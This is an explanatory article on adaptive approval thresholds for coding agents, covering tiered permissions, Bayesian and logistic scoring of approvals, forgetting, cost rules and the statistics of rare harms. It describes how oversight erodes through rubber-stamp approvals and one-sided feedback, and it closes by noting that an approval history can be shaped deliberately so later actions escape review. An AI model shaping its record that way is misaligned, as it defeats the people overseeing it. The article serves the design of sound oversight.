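# Adaptive approval thresholds learned from human approval history

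## What an adaptive approval threshold is

A software agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, installing packages and calling outside services. Some of these actions can do harm, so most agents ask a person for permission before certain steps. An adaptive approval threshold is a rule that uses the person's past answers to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. As more answers come in, the agent asks less often about kinds of action the person reliably allows and more often about kinds the person refuses.

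In the simplest case, one developer uses one coding agent and answers its approval prompts. An approval prompt is a request to allow or deny one proposed action before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt for running a test suite shows the command `npm test`, a one-line description and a short menu of answers. The approval history is a stored record of each proposed action and the developer's answer.

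Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval at run time. They report that a single request to Claude Code, such as refactoring an authentication module, can raise dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service, and that each prompt interrupts the developer's other work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that when prompts frustrated users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, some switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions and others approved commands whose consequences they did not fully understand. Prompting too often can therefore leave developers less protected than prompting rarely.

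Developers still want to hear from coding agents sometimes. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones and two more only when something risky or unexpected came up, yet 13 named subtle bugs that slip past review as a leading concern. The sample is small, but it illustrates the design problem, which is to have the agent ask fewer questions while still asking the right ones.

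### Types, tiers and thresholds

The system groups similar actions into action types, such as running tests or editing files in one folder, so that it can use old answers to guide new decisions. These types can be wide or narrow. In Claude Code's rule syntax, `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers every command of the version-control program git, including those that overwrite other people's work. A wide type collects decisions quickly but mixes harmless actions with dangerous ones, whereas a narrow type mixes them less but may take months to collect enough decisions to be useful.

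Each action then gets a tier, or level of review. Four tiers are enough for most purposes: allow, allow and flag for later inspection, ask, and block. The first two auto-approve the action, meaning they let it proceed without human approval, and differ only in what the developer sees afterwards. A threshold is a boundary between tiers, and it is adaptive when it moves as approvals and denials accumulate.

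Some systems set the boundary by counting decisions. They move a type of action from ask to allow after enough decisions with a high enough share of approvals. Others score each action, roughly by the predicted probability that this person would approve it, and divide the scale into bands. Hedwig, the prototype coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, silently approves actions that score above 0.90, approves and flags those between 0.20 and 0.90, and asks about those below 0.20. The range in which a system still asks is its ask band. Hedwig's is narrow, so unless a separate rule stops it, an action that scores 0.30 goes ahead and the developer learns of it from a summary line.

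The error to watch for is the false allow, an auto-approved action that the person would have refused. Some false allows are too harmful to risk at all, so designers add hard limits that no amount of approval history can relax. Claude Code's deny rules are an example, since they apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips prompts.

### Four ways of deciding when to ask

Agents in use or under study rely on fixed tiers, standing allow-rules, rules or scores learned from the approval history, or a model reviewer to decide when to ask for approval. Only the learned rules and scores are based on a person's accumulated answers.

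Fixed tiers are lists that someone writes by hand. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only shell commands that run without a prompt, and users and administrators can add allow, ask and deny rules. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Codex has the equivalent decisions allow, prompt and forbidden, and applies the most restrictive one that matches. The developer's answers don't change the rules in either system, so an ask rule for pushes still triggers a prompt after a thousand approvals. This is tedious, but it also makes the system easy to predict.

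A standing allow-rule is a saved rule that auto-approves every later match, and the developer usually creates it by clicking a "don't ask again" option. In Claude Code, choosing that option for `npm test` saves a rule for all future sessions in the same repository, whereas a similar approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. OpenAI's *Rules* says that Codex may draft and propose a command-prefix rule when it asks to run a command outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can act freely. A prefix rule matches the opening words of a command. For example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, covers that command with any arguments after it, but does not match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. When a simple script chains several commands, Codex checks each one separately, so a rule that allows staging files with `git add` does not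 also approve a deletion command that follows it.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Smart Approvals*, introduces the feature as one that learns from approval patterns, but then specifies that it does not learn automatically. Codex proposes a rule, and the developer accepts the rule, accepts the command once, or declines. OpenAI's documentation does not mention any count of earlier approvals behind a proposal. On that description, the feature is a standing allow-rule whose pattern is drafted by Codex. It learns from the developer only in a very limited sense, since one answer governs every later matching command.

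Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python program it writes. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do. Among the 21 systems they examined, they found none with a principled way to both widen and narrow those permissions.

Some rules are drawn from a record of many actions. Claude Code includes a modest version of this approach. Anthropic's *Commands* lists `/fewer-permission-prompts`, which scans past transcripts for common read-only calls and adds a prioritized list of them to the project's allow rules. *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* (Masaoka, 2026), written by an employee of a reseller of Anthropic's products, describes a run of the command. It reads up to 50 recent sessions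 across all projects, counts calls, discards anything that changes files or could run arbitrary code, and offers up to 20 calls that appeared three or more times. From the 617 calls in Masaoka's transcripts, it added four tools, all for looking up documentation. The frequent shell commands were either already on the built-in list or too risky to add. As Masaoka describes it, the command counts how often a call occurs and gives no separate weight to denials, so the history mainly supplies candidates and the safety filter largely determines which are added.

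*Auto-Approval*, a product from Adjudon, which sells oversight software for AI systems, comes closer to a true threshold. An operator defines a pattern, such as refunds under €50 from one customer-support agent. At first, the software approves nothing under the pattern and only counts human reviewers' decisions. The pattern becomes eligible for activation once it has at least 50 observations and an approval rate of at least 95%. The software then requires two different people to sign it off before matching actions can skip the review queue. The pattern can never override a block, an administrator can pause it at any time, and it expires if it fails a re-validation due every 90 days.

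The sign-off matters because a reviewer who clicks through 50 refunds produces the same approval count as one who checks them. The expiry date is needed because reviewers stop seeing matching cases once a pattern is active, so they can't make the rejections that could demote it. This is one-sided feedback, in which the system learns the human verdict only on the actions it asks about.

Learned scores, Hedwig's method, replace the fixed count with a statistical model that updates after each decision.

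A model reviewer is a separate AI model that judges each action by general rules of risk. Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent, which considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Claude Code's auto mode also uses model-based classifiers to handle approvals, according to Anthropic. A model reviewer considers the user's current request but not their approval history. Auto-review will approve a nominally risky action that the user explicitly asked for, but two developers who make the same request in the same environment should get the same verdict, even if one has refused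 such actions all year and the other has approved them.

These methods combine easily. According to Vaughan, Codex applies the written and saved rules first and sends the reviewer only what those rules leave undecided.

### A week of 200 prompts

Suppose the developer answers 200 approval prompts in a week, and the system sorts them into four action types. It then uses a simple count rule to auto-approve any type with at least 30 decisions and an approval rate of at least 95%. In the last column, we assume that the following week brings the same mix of actions.

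| Action type | Decisions | Approved | Approval rate | Tier under the rule | Prompts the following week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 120 | 120 | 100% | Allow | 0 |
| Source edits | 50 | 49 | 98% | Allow | 0 |
| Package installs | 20 | 18 | 90% | Ask | 20 |
| Pushes to the shared repository | 10 | 9 | 90% | Ask | 10 |

Prompts fall from 200 a week to 30, a cut of 85%. If the rule starts from an empty record, the system must still ask about the first 30 test runs and the first 30 edits, so there are 90 prompts in the first week, a cut of 55%, and 30 a week after that.

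The developer refused four actions in the original week: one edit, two installs and one push. If refusals recur at the same rate, the system still asks about the installs and the push, but it lets the unwanted edit through, which is a false allow. Whether 170 fewer interruptions justify one false allow a week depends on what the edit was. A clumsy variable name is a nuisance that the next reader will fix, but a change to the code that checks passwords may be a security hole.

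Suppose edits have moved to the allow tier, and the developer, reviewing the day's changes, finds one she would have refused and marks it as denied. The tally for edits goes from 49 of 50 to 49 of 51, or 96.1%. This is still above the bar, so the count rule leaves edits in the allow tier. A second denial would lower the rate to 94.2% and bring the prompts back. If the system also counted edits it made without asking as approvals, each denial would lower the rate even less.

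One denial should have more effect than that, and the best response is local and immediate. If the edit touched the password code, edits in that folder return to ask and start their own record, while the remaining edits stay at allow. Hedwig has a similar manual control that lets a developer withdraw trust from a single topic and bring back a check-in on every later change to it, whatever the earlier record. If the system cannot tell what was wrong with the edit, it can return all edits to ask until 30 fresh decisions meet the 95% bar. In a week of the same mix, that adds 30 prompts and lowers the saving from 85% to 70% for that week. Making trust quicker to lose than to gain seems right, because Shukla and colleagues estimate that a needless check-in takes about two seconds of the developer's time, and an unreviewed change that ships can do much more harm.

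### Three dangers

Even a rule that reacts well to denials depends on a record made by a busy person, and that record can be unreliable in three ways. First, the person's standards can slip unnoticed, because each departure that causes no trouble makes the next one look normal, a process called normalization of deviance. Second, the person may approve actions without examining them, and these rubber-stamp approvals can teach the system the wrong rule because the history doesn't distinguish them from considered ones. Third, rare disasters may be missing from the record, so a type of action with no past problems can still include one that deletes a production database.

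Different kinds of evidence bear on these dangers. Mathematics can establish how small a risk a given number of clean approvals can rule out, which matters most for rare disasters. Ordinary usage provides little evidence about such disasters. Trębacz and colleagues built synthetic test cases because traffic inside OpenAI contained too few dangerous ones. Simulations and prototypes can count the prompts saved and the actions wrongly allowed, though often with an artificial stand-in for the person. Prediction studies test whether real people's past decisions predict their later ones. Experiments and interviews with human reviewers are the best sources on careless approval. Usage records from deployed tools show whether people loosen their oversight over time, but rarely whether they were right to. Damage reports describe actual harm, but usually don't count how often the same permission caused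 none.

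## How a rule is learned from approvals and denials

A learned approval rule uses the approval history to estimate how likely the person is to approve the next action, then compares that estimate with one or more thresholds to choose a tier. The count rule in the example week used the raw approval rate as its estimate, which is easy to explain to a user. But a rate of 100% looks the same after three decisions as after 300, and the rate for one action type can't be used to predict decisions about a type the person has never judged. Three increasingly complex models address these problems: a count with a prior, a logistic regression and a Gaussian process.

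### Counting with a Beta prior

The simplest model assumes that each action type has a fixed but unknown approval rate, θ, and keeps a probability distribution over its possible values. A suitable choice is the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). With a = b = 1, every approval rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any decision comes in. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out the update for any series of successes and failures, in which each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. In an approval history, approvals are the successes and denials are the failures.

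Suppose a developer has approved 30 test runs and denied none. The distribution is now Beta(31, 1), and its mean is 31/32, or about 0.97, which is also the predicted probability that she approves the next run. If the rule compares the mean with a 95% bar, the system would stop asking. But the probability that θ exceeds 0.95 is 1 − 0.95^31, or only about 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that she would refuse more than one test run in 20 if the system kept asking. It takes 58 approvals in a row to be 95% sure that θ exceeds 0.95.

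A designer can therefore set the threshold on the mean or on the degree of confidence, and the choice matters. Here are both figures for the example week of 200 prompts, each starting from a uniform prior.

| Action type | Approved | Mean of the distribution | Probability that the true rate exceeds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 120 of 120 | 0.99 | 99.8% |
| Source edits | 49 of 50 | 0.96 | 73% |
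| Package installs | 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 8% |
| Pushes to the shared repository | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 10% |

A rule that required 90% confidence would allow only the test runs, leaving 80 prompts a week instead of the 30 under the count rule. It would also react more strongly to denials. One more denied edit barely changes the raw approval rate, but it lowers the probability that the true rate exceeds 95% from 73% to 49%.

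The prior matters most at the start. Since people approve most of what agents propose, a designer might prefer Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 0.95. With that prior, the same 30 approvals give 92% confidence instead of 80%. However, a rule that auto-approves any action type with a mean of at least 0.95 would then do so before the developer had answered any prompts about it.

The model also has two weaknesses that changing the prior cannot fix. It treats decisions as independent draws from one fixed rate, although 40 near-identical test runs approved in one afternoon are closer to one decision than to 40. It also scores each type separately, so approvals for edits in one folder don't affect the score for edits in the next folder, and it gives all edits within a type the same score, whether they change a comment or the password check.

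### Online logistic regression

Logistic regression scores each action from its features, meaning measurable properties such as the size of the change or whether it touches security code. Each feature has a weight, and the model adds up the weighted features and squeezes the sum into a probability:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, w₀ is a constant, and p is the predicted probability of approval. A sum of zero gives 0.5, a sum of 1 gives 0.73 and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. The word "online" means that the weights change after every decision instead of waiting for a batch of new data. With y = 1 for an approval and y = 0 for a denial, the update is:

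new weight = old weight + η × (y − p) × feature

This formula is one step of gradient descent. It moves the weights in the direction that makes the person's latest decision more probable under the model. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step.

A small example uses two features, a change-risk score from 0 to 1 and a flag for security-related files. The starting weights are 3 for the constant, −2 for change risk and −1 for the flag. The agent proposes an edit to the password code with a change risk of 0.5, so z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p = 0.73. Because p is below the auto-approval threshold of 0.90, the system asks the developer, who refuses.

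At a learning rate of 0.5, the step is 0.5 × (0 − 0.73), or about −0.37. The constant drops to 2.63 and the flag's weight to −1.37. The weight on change risk moves half as far, to −2.18, because the edit's change risk was 0.5. If the agent proposed the same edit again, z would be 0.18 and the score 0.54. The update also changes the scores of other edits.

| Edit | Change risk | Security flag | Score before the denial | Score after |
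|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused edit to the password code | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| A smaller edit to another security file | 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| A minor edit elsewhere | 0.1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

After one denial, the model predicts a much lower chance of approval for edits to security files and a slightly lower chance for everything else. The minor edit stays above 0.90 and still goes ahead without a prompt. This is much closer to the local response a designer would want than the Beta count can produce with one undivided type. However, it depends on the security flag. Without that feature, the model could not distinguish the password code from other code, and the denial would have lowered the predicted chance of approval for all edits of similar risk.

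The factor (y − p) also makes surprising decisions count for more. If the model predicts approval with probability 0.97, another approval moves the weights by 0.03 units and a denial moves them by 0.97, about 32 times as far. The learning rate scales both changes. At a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the refused edit's predicted approval probability would have dropped only from 0.73 to 0.71, and the developer might have had to refuse several more edits before she noticed a difference.

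Shukla and colleagues use logistic regression in Hedwig, with 13 features and starting weights based on the designers' judgement. These weights spare the user a long period of constant prompts. However, plain logistic regression does not show whether a score of 0.94 rests entirely on the designers' guess, as it would on the first day, or on the user's own record, as it would after 500 decisions.

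### A Gaussian process over risk tolerance

Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a model that keeps track of its own uncertainty and also lets evidence about one action bear on similar ones. The input, x, combines the proposed action (the tool, its arguments and the resource it would affect) with the context (the state of the repository, the task and the history of the session). Behind the person's answers, Ou assumes a hidden function f(x) that measures how tolerable the person finds that action in that context. The probability of approval is

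Pr(approve) = Φ(f(x))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, or the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A tolerance of 0 means the person approves half the time. A tolerance of 2 means approval about 98% of the time, and −2 means about 2%. One way to picture this is that the person has a fixed internal limit and applies it with some random variation from one prompt to the next.

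The system never observes f, only approvals and denials, so it starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of f at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Ou multiplies three kernels, one for similarity between the actions, one for similarity between the contexts and one for closeness in time, so a low value in any of them makes the overall similarity low. If two actions have a similarity of 0.9 and their contexts 0.8, but the time factor has decayed to 0.5, the overall similarity is 0.36.

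The kernel lets approvals for writing files in a source folder raise the predicted approval for writing files in the test folder. Likewise, a refusal to let the agent delete a database table with `DROP` lowers the prediction for emptying it with `TRUNCATE`. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose f has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 2, and the answers about the source folder have moved its mean there to 2 and its standard deviation to 0.5. The predicted approval for the source folder is then 0.96. For a second folder with a similarity of 0.9, where the person has never answered a prompt, the prediction is 0.90. At a similarity of 0.5 it is 0.69, and an unrelated action stays at 0.50, so the system asks about it.

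The result then depends on how the designer measures similarity between actions. An ordinary push to a shared repository and a forced push, which can erase colleagues' work, have the same tool name and almost identical arguments. A kernel that compared only the text of the commands would count a hundred approvals of ordinary pushes as evidence for approving a forced push. Ou suggests including reversibility in the comparison, which would separate the two.

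Combining the prior with the answers gives an updated distribution for f, but the formula for approval probability makes the exact result impossible to write down. Ou uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable values of f by a short series of numerical steps and fits a normal distribution around them. At the scale of one project, with hundreds or a few thousand decisions, this is cheap to compute. For a new action whose f has an estimated mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the predicted approval is

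p̂ ≈ Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

and the rule for choosing a tier is:

- allow if p̂ is above an upper threshold
- block if p̂ is below a lower threshold
- ask otherwise

Two actions can have the same estimated mean tolerance but different predictions. Suppose the mean is 2 for both. The developer has judged many actions like the first, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and the formula gives Φ(2/1.12), or about 0.96. Nothing in her history closely resembles the second, so its standard deviation is 2, and the prediction is Φ(2/2.24), or about 0.81. With an upper threshold of 0.95, the system allows the first action and asks about the second. At this threshold and mean, it stops asking once the standard deviation falls below about 0.69. Similarly, with a lower threshold of 0.05, the system would block an action with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because the prediction is 0.04, but it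 would ask if the standard deviation were 2.

The thresholds can stay fixed in this model. Each answer shifts the means and shrinks the uncertainty, which changes which actions fall on either side of the thresholds. Ou expects the ask band to cover fewer actions as a project goes on.

It will not always shrink, because a middling prediction can have two causes. An action can score 0.81 because the system knows little about it, as in the example above, or because a long record shows that the developer approves such actions 81% of the time. Asking more questions helps only in the first case. In the second, the model needs a better description of the action so that it can separate the 19% she refuses from the rest. The rule also directs questions to where the answer is doubtful, which is not necessarily where an answer would teach the model the most. In Ou's simulation, the model learned no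 faster from questions inside the band than from questions asked at random.

### How the rule tightens again

People change their minds, move to new projects and learn from accidents. A model that weighs every past decision equally responds to such changes more slowly as its record grows, so designers add some form of forgetting.

Time decay is the gentlest of these methods. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) describes a version for Beta counts that multiplies a − 1 and b − 1 by the same factor at each update, which pulls the distribution back toward the uniform prior. With a factor of 0.9 a week and no further answers, the 30 clean approvals from the earlier example count as about 10.5 after ten weeks, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 95% falls from 80% to 44%. A system that required 75% confidence would have started asking again well before then.

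Decay discards useful evidence along with the stale, and if decisions arrive at a steady rate, the record can't grow beyond a ceiling. With the same factor of 0.9, an action type that comes up three times a week never accumulates more than the equivalent of 30 decisions, so even a perfect record never raises the confidence above 80%. Under such a rule, the system gains autonomy for common actions but may never gain it for rare ones. That is arguably the right outcome, because a short record proves little.

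In Ou's model, the time kernel reduces the influence of old decisions. It multiplies the similarity between two decisions by e^(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the time between them and λ sets the pace of forgetting. As old answers lose influence, the estimated tolerance drifts back to the prior mean and its uncertainty grows. Both changes push a high prediction down toward the ask band. Ou also mentions a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent decisions. A window is easy to explain, but a denial that drops out of it loses all its influence at once, so an action type can return to the allow tier merely because enough other decisions have been made since.

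A more serious problem arises if the window counts decisions instead of days. Because of one-sided feedback, an auto-approved action type gets no new answers, so its last 50 decisions never change. The same problem affects any decay that advances only with new answers, including the way online logistic regression naturally overwrites what it learned earlier. Forgetting must therefore depend on elapsed time. Even then, as Ou notes, decay does not by itself schedule new questions. The system asks again only after the prediction falls below the threshold, and until then it can't detect a change in the person's standards. Asking about a small random share of the allowed actions would fix this, though some of those prompts would look unnecessary.

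Smooth decay handles sudden changes less well than gradual ones. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) tested discounted Beta counts in simulated settings where the success rates changed over 5,000 steps. With gradual changes, performance varied smoothly with the discount factor. In an unfavourable setting specially built with abrupt changes, mild forgetting was worse than none. Losses were highest at a factor of 0.95, rather than at 1, where nothing is forgotten, because the method had trouble discarding old results.

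Changepoint detection handles abrupt changes directly, by estimating whether the old record still applies. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the current run either grows by one or ends, and the chance that it ends is the hazard rate, for example 1 in 100. The method keeps a separate record for every possible run length and shifts probability toward the run lengths that predicted the latest observation well. The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, so Adams and MacKay suggest discarding those whose probability has become negligible.

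Suppose the developer approves 30 package installs and then, after reading about a compromised package, starts refusing them. Suppose also that her standards either stayed the same or changed right after the thirtieth approval, with a prior probability of 1 in 100 for the change. If they stayed the same, the chance that she refuses the next install is 1/32. If they changed, the estimate restarts from a uniform prior and the chance is 1/2. After one refusal, the probability of a change is about 14%. A second refusal in a row raises it to 64%, and a third to 94%.

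After those three refusals, a plain Beta count would still predict approval with probability 0.89, because it also counts the 30 approvals. Comparing the two explanations gives 0.24. This method responds quickly to a cluster of denials but ignores an isolated one, which is useful against noise but a weakness where a single denial is the only warning. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) adds the same run-length calculation to a system that learns by trial and error, so the two are easy to combine.

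Designers can also give denials more weight than approvals. If each denial of a source edit adds five to b instead of one, the record of 49 approvals and one denial becomes Beta(50, 6), with a mean of 0.89, and it takes 64 further approvals to bring the mean back to 0.95. The extra weight makes sense because a denial usually takes some thought, while an approval may be a reflex. However, the weighted mean underestimates how often the developer approves source edits. If the aim is only to reflect that false allows do more harm than needless prompts, it's cleaner to keep the unweighted estimate and raise the threshold.

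Claude Code tightens approval by counting blocked actions, without using probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent falls back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. The classifier is a model, but the same two counts would work for human denials. Three in a row would detect a sudden change, and 20 in a session would detect a slow accumulation.

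### Where the boundary should lie

Whether the upper threshold should be 0.90, 0.95 or 0.9999 depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out the general method for LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to schedule appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help and could then do nothing, ask or act. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against that probability. The best option changes at two points where these lines cross, first from doing nothing to asking, then from asking to acting.

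The same reasoning produces the allow, ask and block tiers. Suppose that an unwanted action costs $20 to undo, that blocking a wanted one wastes $5 of work, and that a prompt costs $0.50 and always gets a correct answer. If the person wants the action with probability p, allowing it costs $20 × (1 − p) on average and blocking it costs $5 × p. The system should then block when p is below 0.10, allow when p is above 0.975, and ask in between. If a prompt cost more than $4, the system should never ask, because either allowing or blocking would always be cheaper.

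Reviewers don't always answer correctly, so the rule needs a term for their attention. The following derivation is our own. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, c the loss from the interruption, and d the detection rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses.

- The expected cost of auto-approving is qL.
- The expected cost of asking is c + q(1 − d)L, since harmful actions that the reviewer misses still go ahead.

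Asking is cheaper when c + q(1 − d)L is less than qL, which simplifies to

q × d × L > c

An approval prompt is worth showing when the probability of harm, times the detection rate, times the loss, exceeds the burden of the interruption.

If a harmful action could lose $10,000, an interruption costs $0.50, and the reviewer catches every harmful action, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.50/10,000, or 1 in 20,000. An inattentive reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers, raises this threshold more than sevenfold, to 0.50/1,360, or about 1 in 2,720.

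An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm falls between these two limits. Auto-approving it carries an expected loss of $1.00. Asking an attentive reviewer costs $0.50 and removes the risk, so the prompt saves $0.50. Asking the inattentive reviewer also costs $0.50 but leaves $0.86 of the expected loss, for a total of $1.36. The rule therefore recommends auto-approval when the reviewer is inattentive, although the action is no safer and still carries an expected loss of $1.00 each time it runs.

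The calculation behind that result compares only two options, so others may still be worthwhile when a prompt no longer is. A clearer prompt could raise the detection rate, a backup could reduce the loss, and a sandbox could reduce the probability of harm. If none of these is available, blocking the action is better than allowing it when the expected loss exceeds the value of the work that blocking would prevent.

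*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a closely related rule for deciding when a person should check a figure that software has read from a document. Review lowers the expected loss when the probability that the figure is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that an error remains after review. If the reviewer misses a constant share of the errors, so that r = q(1 − d), this condition reduces to the one above. The paper is purely theoretical and warns that review can also introduce errors. Approval prompts can do this too, when the reviewer refuses a harmless action. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions and each wrong refusal wastes $20 of work, a prompt effectively costs $0.70, and the limits in the example move to about 1 in 14,300 and 1 in 1,940.

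The paper also concludes that no single threshold suits cases with different consequences. If an interruption again costs $0.50, the highest probability of harm at which auto-approval is still cheaper varies greatly with the size of the loss.

| Possible loss | Reviewer catches everything | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | 37% |
| $100 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| $1,000 | 0.05% | 0.37% |
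| $10,000 | 0.005% | 0.037% |

If every refusal marked a harmful action, an approval threshold of 0.95 would let the system act without asking when the chance of harm was as high as 5%. With an attentive reviewer, that is sensible if the possible loss is about $10, roughly the cost of a few minutes of cleanup. If the possible loss is $10,000, that chance is 1,000 times too high. A system that applies one threshold to all its actions will ask too often when the possible loss is small or too rarely when it is large.

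The other quantities vary as well. Delay can raise the loss. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that participants mostly dealt with an agent's error by going back through its whole history, finding the cause, correcting it and redoing the work. A bad edit that costs $5 to fix at once may cost $25 after 20 more steps have built on it. With a 5% chance of error and an attentive reviewer, that raises the value of a prompt from $0.25 to $1.25, enough to justify asking. The interruption cost also rises when the person is concentrating on something else. If frequent prompts wear down attention, each extra one lowers the detection rate for all the others, a cost the simple formula leaves out.

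One response to that hidden drawback is to cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an interruption budget and scores it by the reward it earns on the task minus a penalty for using the user's attention. A budget for approval prompts would mean ranking the proposed actions by q × d × L and asking about those at the top. But an agent proposes its actions one at a time, so it has to decide whether to ask about one before it knows what comes later.

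### Approval is not safety

The cost rule requires q, the probability of harm, but the three models only estimate approval. The Beta count estimates how often the person approves a type of action, while the logistic regression and the Gaussian process estimate whether the person will approve a particular action. A person may refuse a harmless action as a matter of taste, as when a developer rejects a working edit because she dislikes the variable names, or may approve a harmful command that she did not recognise or did not read. If the system uses 1 − p, the estimated probability of refusal, in place of q, it will therefore ask too often about harmless actions that people dislike and too rarely about harmful ones that they usually approve.

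If the developer habitually approves installs from an untrusted source, more data will not correct the problem. A better model with a longer history will predict those approvals more accurately and auto-approve the installs with greater confidence. In Ou's terms, the model has learned the developer's risk tolerance, as Ou designed it to.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot prototype that estimates the user's trust separately from the system's trustworthiness. It estimates trust from accepted and rejected outputs and the user's own ratings, and trustworthiness from technical evidence. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set margin, the prototype flags over-trust and responds with warnings or extra prompts to the chatbot. An approval system built this way could avoid loosening a threshold when approvals rose but the evidence of safety did not. The two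 quantities are hard to measure separately, however. In the prototype, a human observer enters the technical evidence by hand, and Ding and colleagues describe these entries as judgements, not measurements of output quality. A coding agent would need another source for its estimate of harm, such as incident records, trial runs on a copy of the system, or a model reviewer.

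## Mathematical limits on what an approval history can show

Records of outcomes are direct evidence about safety, so a system that has them does not have to infer safety from approvals. However, a short record without harm, such as 300 actions of one type, is weak evidence about rare events, and the worst harms are usually rare.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose each action causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n actions pass without harm is then (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

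(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples of more than 30 and warn that a complication missing from a series may still happen later.

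After 300 actions, all harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful actions is 1%. At that rate, the next 10,000 auto-approved actions would include about 100 harmful ones. After 3,000 harmless actions, the limit is 0.1%, or about 10 harmful actions in the next 10,000. The true number may be zero in both cases, but the record cannot rule out the higher figure. The system would need about 584,000 harmless actions, with no harmful ones, to show with 95% confidence that the chance of any harm in the next 10,000 is at most 5%.

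With an attentive reviewer, the cost rule from the previous section favours auto-approval when the chance of harm is below 5% for a possible loss of $10, or below 1 in 20,000 for a possible loss of $10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5% takes about 60 clean actions. Showing that it is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000, or nearly six years of work at 200 actions a week. A single developer's record can therefore justify auto-approving actions whose worst outcome is a few minutes of cleanup, but not actions that could destroy something expensive.

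One objection to using a cautious upper limit is that the cost rule requires the expected probability of harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends a prior that includes whatever else is known. With a uniform prior, the expected probability after n clean actions is 1/(n + 2), so reaching 1 in 20,000 would take about 20,000 clean actions. With a Beta(½, ½) prior, which can also be considered neutral, it would take about 10,000. The paper criticizes such priors because they can lead to conflicting advice like this.

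An informative prior based on other users' incident reports is better, but the local record then adds little to the estimate. Suppose those reports suggest that one action in 10,000 causes harm, and the designer gives that estimate the weight of 10,000 observations, as a Beta(1, 9,999) prior. After 300 clean actions the expected probability of harm is 1 in 10,300, and after 3,000 it is 1 in 13,000.

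*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose each of 300 tasks used each of ten action types once, and nothing went wrong. The rule of three gives each action type an upper limit of 1%, and these add up to a limit of 10% per task. But all 300 tasks passed without harm, so applying the rule to whole tasks gives a limit of only 1% per task. A designer who wants to estimate the risk per task should therefore count whole tasks instead of adding the limits for each action type.

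All these figures assume independent trials. If the 300 actions came from ten sessions, and the actions within each session had to be either all harmless or all harmful, the record amounts to ten trials, and the exact upper limit is 26%.

An approval history is a reliable guide to future actions only if the mix of actions stays the same. A new project or a new version of the agent's model can introduce actions that the old record does not represent. A history can also be shaped deliberately so that later actions pass without review, and then even a long history is not evidence that those actions are safe.

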